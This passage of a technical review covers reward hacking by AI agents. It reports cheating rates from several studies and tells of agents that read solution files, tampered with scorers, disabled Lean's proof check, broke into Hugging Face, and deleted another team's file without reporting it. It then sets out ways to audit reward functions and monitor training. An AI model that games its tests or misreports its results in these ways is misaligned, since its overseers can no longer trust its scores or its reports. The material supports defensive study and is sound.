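|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

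The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it was given any documents, so the documents mainly made it honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

The evidence that capability training makes models reason more about the grader is less direct. In March 2026, researchers at OpenAI described elaborate reasoning about oversight by the end of capability training. In a separate set of tests, however, Højmark and colleagues found that the two checkpoints they examined mentioned the grader in similar shares of their written reasoning, 30% to 32%. A model can also act on a belief about the grader without writing it down, so the study measured behaviour.

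The researchers also applied the method to two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks until they learned to edit the tests. This training raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so at least gpt-oss-120b had learned something broader than how to edit them.

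The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. They do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The method may also be biased towards finding a preference for the grader. When Højmark and colleagues trained a model to please users, it still slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests. The change between checkpoints is therefore more reliable than the size of the preference at any one checkpoint.

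### Tests with planted exploits

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted exploits in text-based games such as Wordle so that a program could detect their use with certainty. The agent can browse a simulated file system while it plays. In some single-player games, it can find a bug in the game's code or a file with the solution. In two-player games, it can read its opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent sees.

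They tested 12 models on 21 games, with five runs per game. Each run consisted of three games in a row, and one exploit in any of them was enough to count the whole run. The models' average rates ranged from 8.5% to 28.5%, but these averages hide large differences between the four exploits:

| Model | Solution file | Bug | Reading opponent's instructions | Inserting text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
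| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 8.5% |
| o3 | 29.1% | 35% | 0% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% | 20.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% | 25.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% | 28.5% |

Testing GPT-5.4 only with solution files would have suggested that it never cheats. The rates for individual exploits are also imprecise. The rates for the bug come from at most 25 runs per model, so one run changes them by at least four percentage points.

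In further experiments with five of the models, harder games generally led to more exploits. Forbidding exploits reduced but did not eliminate them, and telling a model that its existence depended on winning made little difference. When models played ten Wordle games in a row, a model that had read the solution once almost always did so again. The model's memory of the earlier games included the location of the solution file, which explains the repetition more simply than calling it addictive, as Roth and colleagues do.

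Efroni (2026) has since applied the same method to programming and command-line tasks in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. Planted shortcuts can produce much higher rates. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which hides them in machine-learning tasks, 57.1% of runs by seven agents counted as reward hacking. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid.

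### Newer models

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers more recent models, in December 2026. For each of 20 models, the tracker reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios use 11 environments and that each variant runs five times, which makes at least 125 runs per model.

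Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most often, in 62.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, so models from the same company can differ widely.

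The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to find a hidden string by hacking a simulated system within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model attempted to cheat at least some of the time, and that the frequency of attempts did not consistently rise or fall with capability. AISI concludes that the details of training matter a great deal.

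### Why rates from different tests are not comparable

The tests measure different behaviors. Roth and colleagues count any reading of the solution file, even if the agent then solves the puzzle by itself. Gray Swan's example of the deleted file would fit none of Thaman's six categories, because the agent did not exploit the evaluation.

Rates also depend on how many tasks contain a loophole. A model that exploits 40% of the loopholes available to it will have a rate of 40% if every task contains one, but only 4% if one task in ten does. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions with no planted loopholes and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. The 57.1% rate in *BAITBENCH* therefore does not mean that its agents are almost 30 times more dishonest.

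The measured rate also depends on the unit of counting. If a model has an independent 10% chance of exploiting each game, it will exploit at least one game in 27% of three-game runs. For the separate tasks, Thaman counts single steps instead.

Even a single model's rate varies between tests. The rate for o3 was 11.8% in Thaman's standard tasks and 16.0% in the games, but it ranged from 0% to 35% across the four planted exploits. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, avoided numerical comparisons between tests that measured different things. Comparing models within one test is safer, though the ranking may not hold on other tests.

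### Defective tasks or a learned tendency

Researchers disagree about whether these exploits come mainly from faulty tasks or from the models. The best-documented case for faulty tasks is in *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (Accio Team, 2026), a report on Occamy-1.0, a model for office work. The team audited 4,352 complete records of the agent's work. Programs first searched for suspicious behaviour, then reviewers examined each record in context, and a second review covered every suspected case. The team confirmed an exploit only if it could link a specific action to manipulation of the evaluation.

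It confirmed four cases of reward hacking, fewer than one in a thousand, all from repeated attempts at the same task. The team concludes that, for a model of this size, reward hacking arose mainly from defects in the tasks and the evaluation system rather than from strategic deception.

The concentration in one task is limited evidence against a strong tendency to exploit loopholes, because a model with that tendency would have produced the same pattern if only that task had a usable loophole. To check this, the team would need to know how many of the other tasks could have been exploited. The low count may also reflect earlier repairs. During training, agents had found answers on public websites and in grading files that were exposed too early, so the team now adds those files only after the agent has finished. Ruling out deception does not rule out a learned tendency either, because training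 can reinforce exploits without the model intending to deceive anyone.

The team explains how a defective task can create such a tendency. Developers often select training tasks that a model passes some of the time. This should exclude tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, but the model may sometimes pass such a task by reading a database it was not supposed to open. The task then appears to be usefully difficult, and training on it reinforces the exploit.

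Exploit rates ranged from 0.8% to 62.8% across models given the same scenarios. Defective tasks alone cannot explain that range, which suggests that some models have learned a tendency to exploit their scoring. Thaman also cites Taylor and colleagues (2025), who trained models on minor reward hacks and found that the models then exploited new settings.

Agents may also seek out information about their scoring. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the scorer worked, not stealing the answers.

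### What should happen when a loophole is closed

If defective tasks are the whole explanation, an agent should return to honest work once the loophole is gone, and it should exploit loopholes in new tasks no more often than a similar model that never encountered the first one. If training has taught the agent a general tendency to cheat, it should look for another way to cheat and exploit new loopholes more often than the similar model does.

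Thaman tested repairs that protected files, restricted access and made the checks stricter. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The repairs are worthwhile, but the result fits both explanations, because an agent cannot copy answers from a file it can no longer open, whatever its tendencies.

AISI describes a case that fits a learned tendency better. It had accidentally made one task impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation system. The faulty setup ruled out an honest solution but did not provide this way of cheating.

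Cheating can also carry over to new tasks without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, built on six models, that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen only an empty record. The carry-over came from what the agents had seen, so starting a fresh session might remove it, whereas a tendency acquired in training would remain.

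In a direct test, researchers would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, with a loophole available to only one copy. They would then close the loophole and count each copy's attempts, successful or not, to exploit different loopholes in new tasks. They would need to repeat the training several times to separate the effect of the loophole from chance differences between runs. The comparison of Redwood's models with their originals is similar, but it measured whose coding style the models followed, not how often they exploited new loopholes.

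## Auditing a reward specification before training

Closing a loophole is easier before training than afterwards, when the agent may already have learned to look for others. An auditor can find many loopholes in the reward specification without training the full agent. This involves listing the reward terms, calculating what different behaviours would earn, searching for high-reward behaviours that nobody anticipated, and comparing the results with people's judgement.

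### Listing the terms

Take a hypothetical language-model agent at a customer support desk. It earns 1 for each ticket it closes and 0.1 for each message it sends, and it loses 2 for each complaint. Complaints come from a survey, which the ticket system sends only when the agent closes a ticket as "resolved". The auditor records where each number comes from, what limits it, when it applies and who can influence it:

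| Term | Source | Size | Cap | Condition | Who can influence it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket closed | Status field in the ticket system | +1 | None | Any closing code | The agent |
| Message sent | Log of outgoing messages | +0.1 | None | Ticket is open | The agent |
| Complaint | Customer survey | −2 | One survey per ticket | Ticket closed as "resolved" | The customer, and the agent through the closing code |

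The last column shows a fault. The agent chooses the closing code, which determines whether the customer gets a survey, so it can avoid the only penalty by choosing a code that doesn't trigger the survey. The same column also gives the arrows for a causal influence diagram.

The auditor should take the terms from the code that will run, because a written description can differ from it, as apparently happened with the slide-making agent. The code also contains terms that people forget to write down, such as the score for a crashed episode or an answer the parser cannot read. The auditor should also note when each reward arrives. If an episode lasts one shift and customers answer the survey two days later, the penalty never enters the return.

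### Calculating what each behaviour earns

The auditor then estimates how long each behaviour takes and how much reward it earns. These behaviours should include the intended one, the easiest way to trigger each reward term, doing nothing, and calling any tool that always succeeds.

Suppose solving a ticket takes 12 minutes and 5 messages and leads to a complaint 5% of the time. The agent then earns an average of 1 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 1.4 per solved ticket. Falsely closing a ticket takes one minute, and 90% of surveyed customers complain. The agent can also send a filler message every half minute.

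| Behaviour | Time | Reward | Reward per minute | Per minute if every closure triggers a survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the ticket | 12 min | 1.4 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Close it falsely as "duplicate" | 1 min | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| Close it falsely as "resolved" | 1 min | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Send filler messages | 0.5 min | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Look up a ticket's status | Any | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Do nothing | Any | 0 | 0 | 0 |

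Under the original rules, closing tickets as duplicates earns more than eight times as much reward per minute as solving them. Surveying every closure removes that incentive, but sending filler messages still earns more than solving tickets.

Rewarding at most five messages per ticket would not fix this. The agent could send five messages on one open ticket, move on to the next, and keep earning 0.2 per minute until it ran out of tickets. Removing the message reward works better. Solving a ticket then earns 0.9, or 0.075 per minute, which is more than anything else in the table.

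That result depends heavily on the estimate that 90% of false closures lead to a recorded complaint. If half the customers ignore the survey, only 45% do. A false closure then earns 0.10 per minute, while solving tickets earns about 0.08, so the agent again has an incentive to close tickets falsely. An auditor should therefore calculate how far each estimate could be wrong before the ranking changes. In this example, false closures earn less than solving tickets only if more than about 46% of them lead to a complaint.

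The unit of time also has to match whatever limits the episode. Suppose training limits turns instead of minutes, and solving a ticket takes 12 turns: five messages, six lookups and one closure. Solving tickets under the original rules still earns about 0.12 per turn, but a filler message now earns only 0.1, so it is no longer worth sending.

If each episode covers a single ticket and ends when the agent closes it, the auditor should compare total rewards rather than reward rates. Without discounting, an honest solution earns 1.4, more than the 1.0 for falsely marking the ticket as a duplicate. But an agent that sends filler for an hour before closing the ticket collects 12 from the messages alone. The same three reward terms therefore favour different exploits depending on how the episode is defined.

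It also helps to fill in the table for an agent that is still learning. Without the message reward, an agent whose customers complain more than half the time loses reward on average by closing tickets. It would do better to only look up ticket statuses, though a competent agent would not.

### What the table misses

The table contains only behaviours that someone thought of. An agent might refund every customer immediately, which takes three minutes and leads to complaints 1% of the time. Even without the message reward, this earns 0.33 per minute, over four times as much as solving tickets. The reward has no term for the cost of the refunds. The distortion index likewise covers only qualities that someone has listed.

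Averages can hide an incentive to choose easier work. The 12-minute average might combine password resets that take 3 minutes with network faults that take 40. If complaint rates are equal, resets earn 0.3 per minute and network faults about 0.02, so an agent that can pick its tickets would leave the network faults in the queue. Splitting the row by ticket type shows this difference in reward.

The table can show whether the intended behaviour is the most profitable one listed, but not which behaviour training will find, since an agent may settle on a less profitable one, as the slide-making agent did. Filling in the table takes little more than estimating durations and error rates, so it is a sensible first check, but an auditor needs other methods to find behaviours missing from it.

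### Searching for loops

One such method is to draw a small model of the environment as a graph, with states as points and actions as arrows labelled with their rewards. A computer can then search for cycles with a positive total reward. The Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, can find them if the signs of the rewards are reversed. Its running time grows with the number of states multiplied by the number of arrows, so it can handle a model with thousands of states.

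At the support desk, the model would include reopening a closed ticket, an action missing from the table. The agent can close a ticket, reopen it and close it again, earning 1 for each closure. Surveying every closure doesn't prevent this, because the system sends only one survey per ticket. The first false closure loses 0.8 on average, and every later one gains 1. If closing and reopening take a minute each, the loop earns 0.5 per minute. Rewarding each ticket's closure only once, or subtracting 1 when the agent reopens it, would remove this gain.

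Many positive cycles are harmless, such as taking a ticket, solving it and taking the next one. The auditor therefore has to judge which cycles do useful work and compare the cycles' reward per step. *Average-reward model-free reinforcement learning*, a 2020 review, describes a robot that can earn a reward of 5 on a five-state trip to a printer or 20 on a ten-state trip to a mail room. The longer trip earns 2 per state, compared with 1 for the shorter trip.

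If a reward is only supposed to mark progress, an agent should earn no net reward for leaving a level of progress and returning to it. *ViStep-RL* (2026), a paper on training visual agents, considers rewards that depend on the agent's previous and current progress, both between 0 and 1. It proves that such a reward sums to zero over every cycle if and only if it is a difference of potentials, h(new) − h(old).

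The proof also provides a practical test. Let F(x, y) be the reward for moving from progress x to progress y, and define h(x) as the reward for going from 0 to x. If the loop from 0 to x and back pays nothing, then F(x, 0) must be −h(x). If the loop from 0 to x to y and back to 0 also pays nothing, then

h(x) + F(x, y) − h(y) = 0

so F(x, y) = h(y) − h(x). The argument never uses a loop of more than three moves. If progress takes 11 values, from 0 to 1 in tenths, checking the 121 three-move loops through zero is enough to rule out profitable loops of any length. This applies without discounting. With discounting, the designer should check for the potential-based form described earlier.

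A small model fails when it omits the detail that makes a loop rewarding, such as how long the boat's targets took to reappear. Loops are also hard to identify in language-model agents, because every new message creates a new state and the agent never returns to exactly the same one.

*DeLoop* (2026) counts a tool-using agent's step as a repeat if the agent makes an earlier tool call again with identical arguments and receives the same result. In one example, an agent counting clusters of servers made the same search three times without marking the server it had found. An auditor can record some runs of the untrained model, mark the repeats and add up the reward on those steps. If the total is positive, the specification rewards steps that add no information. The auditor would find repeated status calls on an empty presentation this way, but would miss filler messages with slightly different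 wording.

### Training a cheap policy on one term

Another way to find missing behaviours is to train a small model on a single reward term and observe what it does. A model rewarded only for messages might learn to ask "Is there anything else?" indefinitely, and one rewarded only for closures might discover the reopening loop even if nobody had diagrammed it. The auditor then adds each behaviour to the table and scores it with the full reward, since the other terms may already remove the incentive for it.

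*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method for learned reward models. One model, the Hacker, searches for weaknesses in a fixed reward model, and another, the Auditor, learns to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal activity. A Hacker trained to game the reward on code also became more sycophantic, although it was not directly rewarded for this. This is a good reason to discard such a model after the audit rather than train the real agent from it.

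The method requires one short training run per term, plus time to read the results. Its main weakness is that a low-compute model may miss an exploit that a stronger agent would find, as happened with the Oracle task in NetHack.

### Sanity checks from autonomous driving

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, proposed eight checks for reward functions and applied them to 19 publications on self-driving cars. They treat failing any of the first four as a fault and failing the others as a warning. Each has an equivalent at the support desk:

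| What to look for | Example at the support desk |
|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | The message reward pays for a way of working, not for a result |
| A ranking that people would reject | An hour of false duplicates scores higher than an hour of solved tickets |
| The wrong tolerance for risk | Closing a ticket pays even when a complaint is quite likely |
| A loophole the agent can learn | Closing and reopening the same ticket |
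| A missing outcome | The cost of refunds |
| Two terms for the same outcome | Adding a satisfaction score from the survey that already records complaints |
| Tuning by trial and error | Changing the complaint penalty until one trained agent looks good |
| An incomplete specification | Leaving out the episode length or discount factor |

The auditor checks the ranking by choosing two episodes that everyone would rank the same way and calculating the return of each. Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They could make this comparison for nine reward functions, assuming no discounting, and seven gave the crash a higher return.

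A reward function can pass this test and still tolerate far too much risk. To measure its tolerance, the auditor takes a safe option, a gamble that succeeds and the same gamble when it fails. The indifference point is the probability of success p at which the gamble is worth exactly as much as the safe option:

G(safe) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(failure)

Suppose a successful 10-kilometre trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0, and a trip that ends in a crash halfway returns −50. Driving breaks even with staying parked when the probability of a successful trip, p, is 5/6, or five successful trips for every crash. Including the half-trip before the crash, that is one crash every 55 kilometres. A car that crashes every 60 kilometres would therefore earn more by driving than by staying parked, even though the crash penalty is five times the reward for a successful trip.

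Knox and colleagues made this conversion for all nine reward functions. By their rough estimate, even the strictest would favour driving for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real safety standards do not apply.

Without the message reward, the support desk agent's expected reward is the same for closing a ticket as for leaving it open when the chance of a complaint is 50%. If a manager wants the agent to leave a ticket open whenever that chance exceeds 10%, the complaint penalty would need to be 10 instead of 2.

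A realistic penalty can stop an agent from trying at all early in training. In the driving example, an acceptable rate of one crash per 500,000 kilometres would require a penalty of about 500,000, and a car that still crashes often would learn to stay parked. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and gradually raising it to its true value. The low initial penalty is then temporary shaping, separate from the specification of what the designers want.

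One check for loopholes starts with an episode that contains bad behaviour. The auditor changes the episode as little as possible to remove that behaviour, then scores both versions with the reward function. If the original scores higher, the reward probably encourages the behaviour. The check requires such an episode, which can come from a simple policy.

The warning signs were also common. All eight research groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had tuned the reward by trial and error. Such tuning can fit the reward to one algorithm and one length of training, so the reward may fail if the final run uses a different algorithm or trains for longer. Of the ten publications that Knox and colleagues studied most closely, only one fully stated the reward function, the discount factor, the conditions for ending an episode and the length of a time step. These omissions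 matter because, as in the support desk example, the best exploit can depend on how the episode is defined.

The checks need no training and little computation, but they depend on someone choosing episodes that reveal flaws in the reward. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 survey of the same field, argues that nobody can verify by hand whether a reward encourages unwanted behaviour in a domain as complex as driving. It suggests using software that generates critical traffic situations as a first step towards automating this verification.

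### Scoring agreement with people's rankings

Comparing many episodes gives a more complete picture than comparing two. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the comparison into a single number, the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person ranks a set of episodes, called trajectories, and the auditor ranks them again by their return. The coefficient is

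(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the ranking by return, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

Suppose a support manager ranks an hour of each behaviour, from best to worst, as solving tickets, doing nothing, sending filler and closing false duplicates. The original reward puts only one of the six pairs in the right order, with solving tickets above doing nothing, so the coefficient is (1 − 5)/6, or −0.67. Surveying every closure corrects three more pairs and raises the coefficient to 0.33. Removing the message reward puts five pairs in the right order and leaves filler tied with doing nothing, which gives 5/√30, or 0.91.

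Potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient if all episodes start in the same state and the return is calculated over an infinite horizon, so a designer isn't penalised for harmless shaping.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, who had to choose the better of two reward functions for a small grid in which an agent looks for food and water. They chose the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient. The study used a performance measure to rank the episodes, so it doesn't show how well the method works when a person's ranking is inconsistent or mistaken.

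In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) then gave 11 practitioners the harder job of setting eight reward weights for a simulated moon landing. Six of them saw the coefficient, and agents trained on their rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. Both averages are imprecise, with standard errors of 18 and 20 points. Participants adjusted the weights 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it, so it did not save much work. The study also assumed that the eight measured quantities were enough to describe the task. Adjusting weights cannot add a quantity that the specification leaves out, such as the cost of refunds.

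The check mainly requires people's time to rank episodes. In the food-and-water grid, coefficients from 12 episodes correlated highly with those from 1,200, but that environment is very small. The choice of episodes matters more than their number. Twelve ordinary shifts from honest human staff would contain no false duplicates, so the coefficient could be 1 even if the loophole remained. Muslimani and colleagues recommend using episodes with clearly different behaviour, which they obtained by partly training agents on different rewards. The single-term policies would be another good source.

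A high coefficient can also hide a serious error, because every pair counts equally. In one driving example by Muslimani and colleagues, the reward ordered five of six pairs correctly, for a coefficient of 0.67. In the sixth pair, it ranked a policy that crashed 10% of the time above staying parked.

### Measuring the distance between two reward functions

When a designer has a second reward function to compare with, mathematical distances can take the place of human rankings. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced EPIC, which first puts both functions into a standard form that removes any potential-based shaping. It then calculates the correlation ρ between their rewards over a chosen set of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. The distance is

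√((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance between two reward functions is 0 if they are equivalent, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are opposite. Rescaling either reward by a positive factor doesn't change the distance.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance between two reward functions limits regret, meaning the true return lost by optimising the wrong one. The limit holds only if the chosen transitions cover those that the optimised policies will make, but ordinary data tends to leave out exploits.

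They demonstrate this with a reward called Mirage. The agent has to find its way around a wall to a goal. Mirage is identical to the true reward except near one remote spot, where it pays more than at the goal. The table compares it with an ordinary learned reward, Regress:

| Reward | Distance using random moves | Using expert moves | Using both | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
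| True reward | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 | −5.2 |
| Regress | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

With only random moves or only expert moves, Mirage looks closer to the true reward than Regress does, yet the agent trained on Mirage performs terribly. The fault shows up with a mixture of the two because the expert moves often get the agent around the wall, and the random moves then take it off the direct path. An auditor who uses EPIC should therefore include transitions from any exploits already found.

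In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) developed a family of distances that also account for how the environment responds to actions. These distances ignore differences in how two rewards are spread over an action's possible results if the expected reward is the same. A STARC distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order, which is the demanding condition from the theorem on unhackable proxies. The distance bounds the worst-case regret from above and below, in proportion to the range of possible returns.

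In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. Estimates are less reliable in larger environments. For a simulated robot arm, two equivalent rewards should have had a distance of 0, but sampling noise raised the estimate to about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 2. The method still ranked five rewards in the expected order. Such estimates are therefore safer for comparing candidate rewards than for setting a pass mark.

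A middling distance is easy to misread. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, a 2024 paper, halves the distance to give a scale from 0 to 1 and states that almost all pairs of rewards lie close to 0.5. Geometrically, the figure should be about 0.71, because two unrelated rewards in a large environment are nearly at right angles. The random reward for the robot arm scored 0.69 on this scale. Under either figure, a reward at 0.5 is well short of halfway to a good one.

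Both methods need a reference reward, and a designer who could write down the true reward would use it for training. The methods are more useful for checking whether a new version of a specification differs from the old one in more than shaping and scale. The distance they measure doesn't show which behaviour is responsible for a difference or whether an agent will learn it in training. Neither method tests whether an agent can alter the code that calculates the reward. Computation time is rarely an obstacle. Gleave and colleagues compared a set of hand-written rewards for a simple task in under two hours, and in 17 seconds at lower precision.

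### Auditing the code that checks an answer

When the reward comes from running tests, the specification includes the tests, the files around them and the program that collects the score. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) studied how agents exploit such systems. They selected 456 of more than 31,000 public runs on three benchmarks, had three people review each one, and confirmed exploits in 314 (69%). The selection included runs in which people had deliberately prompted exploits, so this percentage is not an estimate of how often agents cheat.

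Many exploits combined several faults in sequence, such as a writable file that let the agent change what the scoring program would later read. In these chains, a fault in collecting the score or handling a failed test came first 5 times and last 77 times. The chains most often began when an agent saw protected information or controlled files that it should not have been able to change. An auditor who reads only the scoring code would therefore miss the beginning of most of these chains.

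Other exploits needed no such intrusion, because the check accepted something it should not have. An agent asked to prove a theorem in the proof language Lean submitted an invalid proof in a file that switched off Lean's own check. The verifier rebuilt the project from scratch in a separate environment, but it used the agent's setting and awarded full marks.

BenchShield uses only a task's files and settings to trace how information and control could pass from the agent to the score. When Zheng and colleagues combined five runs per task, BenchShield recovered the complete chain for 77% to 100% of the known exploits, depending on the benchmark, while an earlier scanner recovered it for 23% to 94%. BenchShield identified the exact channel less often, in 43% to 78% of cases.

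Each pass cost about $2 per task, so the combined results cost about $10 per task. On the most varied benchmark, a single pass found 66% of the chains on average, compared with 77% for the combined passes. These figures measure how many known exploits the method finds but don't count false alarms, and BenchShield deliberately overestimates the possible paths.

Isolation can repair some faults without a scanner. Running the verifier in a separate environment fixed 82% to 95% of the exposed tasks in four categories of fault, including leaked information and writable files. Blocking network access fixed only about 2%. No form of isolation helped when a program treated a crash as a pass or when the tests accepted work that did not meet the task's purpose.

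Finding weak tests requires running incorrect solutions against them. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 recorded solutions that developers had used to train a coding model. It found that 19.4% passed their tests even though they behaved differently from the correct fix in a case the problem description mentioned. Some of these may be honest but incomplete repairs, and training would still reward them.

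The audit also gave a model one attempt to cheat on each task. The model succeeded on 23 of 100 sampled tasks in one benchmark, 9 of 112 in another and 2 of 62 in a third. Checking two sets of training data cost $45.88 and $26.75 in model fees, far less than a training run costs. But one failed attack is weak evidence that a task is safe, since training may give the agent thousands of attempts.

### Filtering tasks and setting the scale

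Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, describe how they prepared 15,000 tasks for training a 122-billion-parameter model to work in a computer terminal. A language model audited the tasks and rejected any with one of four faults:

- the tests enforced a requirement that the instructions did not mention
- the agent could see the tests
- a shortcut could pass without doing the work
- the tests were too weak to confirm that the agent had reached the goal

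The first of these makes honest work fail, so an agent can earn the full reward only through exploits, even though it is not itself a loophole.

One pass of the audit accepted 5,902 tasks, rejected 5,847 and marked 3,251 as borderline. Yang and colleagues then repaired the instructions of 6,875 tasks and audited them again. The three counts add up to 15,000, the size of the final set, so many rejected tasks may have returned after repair. Any weak tests in those tasks would remain weak, because rewriting the instructions can reveal a hidden requirement but doesn't change the tests.

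The benefit of the filters is uncertain. After 70 training steps, a model trained on the filtered tasks solved 61.8% of a separate benchmark, and one trained on a larger unfiltered set solved 59.9%. The gap is less than two of the benchmark's 89 tasks, and these scores measure skill, not how often either model cheated.

T1's reward is the number of tests passed divided by 20, however many tests the task has. Passing 10 of 20 tests earns 0.5 and passing 2 of 4 earns 0.1, whereas rewarding the fraction passed would give 0.5 for both. Yang and colleagues chose a fixed divisor because they had designed harder tasks to have more tests, each representing roughly the same amount of work. It also prevents one unusual attempt from changing the scale for the others.

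The reward was left unnormalised because the model attempted each task only once per step, so there was no group of attempts to compare. A separate network predicted the expected reward instead. Leaving the reward unnormalised also avoids magnifying trivial differences.

A rate table for T1 would still show one concern, which is that one more passing test is worth any number of extra turns. The reward does not penalize turns, and the training does not discount later rewards. Yang and colleagues saw runaway growth in the number of turns in earlier experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model. In the larger run, the average rose from about 10 to 21 turns and then levelled off while the benchmark score continued to improve. When they tried adding a length penalty, the number of turns grew past 50 without levelling off.

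## Detecting exploitation during training

An audit will miss some exploits, so engineers also have to look for them while the agent trains. The average training reward is little help, because an exploit raises it just as real progress does. The slide-making agent's reward rose for 1,000 steps, although the agent completed no presentations for most of that time.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, describes three patterns of exploitation. In a plateau, the true reward stalls while the proxy reward keeps rising. In a divergence, the true reward falls. In a rebound, the agent retreats from an exploit after its early attempts fail, then succeeds later. The harm varies widely. When a verifier wrongly rewarded the word "python", the share of problems solved on the first attempt fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When it wrongly rewarded answers that opened with "Certainly",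 accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. Someone watching only the proxy reward could not tell these runs from successful ones.

### What to log instead

Engineers should log each reward term separately, because the total can rise even when one term falls. For example, if grounding's contribution to the average reward rises by 0.2 and correctness's contribution falls by 0.1, the total still rises.

They should also log how much of the variation in reward each term supplies, since the advantages depend on differences between attempts. Verma recommends checking each term's actual contribution as well as its coefficient. One way to calculate it is

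share of term i = Cov(wᵢmᵢ, r) / Var(r)

Var(r) is the variance of the total reward, and the covariance measures how closely the weighted term varies with that total. The shares add up to 1.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and a secondary term that is uncorrelated with correctness has a standard deviation of 0.2 after weighting. The secondary term accounts for 14% of the reward variance when the agent is right half the time, and 46% at the same weight when the agent is right 5% of the time. With GRPO, the relevant shares are those within each group of attempts. If every attempt in a group fails, the secondary term accounts for all the variance, as the prediction reward did in Wang's experiments.

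The frequency of each action is easy to record and can reveal a loop early. By step 300, status calls made up 33 of the slide-making agent's 35 turns. *SearchArt* (2026), a paper on training search agents, plots tool use during training. A change in frequency gives engineers a reason to read some transcripts, though it may be harmless, since an agent that learns to search will search more.

Finally, they need a measure of the true objective that never enters the reward, such as accuracy on held-out problems or people's ratings of a sample of episodes. Held-out problems are not enough if the same faulty parser scores them. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, proposes scoring every episode with both the training verifier and a panel of verifiers that the agent never trained against. An agent that has only learned to satisfy its training verifier should score well with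 that verifier and badly with the panel. The panel helps only if its members do not share the training verifier's blind spots.

### How many questions the measure needs

If the measure is accuracy on n randomly chosen questions, and the true accuracy is p, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 50% accuracy this gives:

| Questions | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 36 | ±16.3 |
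| 100 | ±9.8 |
| 500 | ±4.4 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

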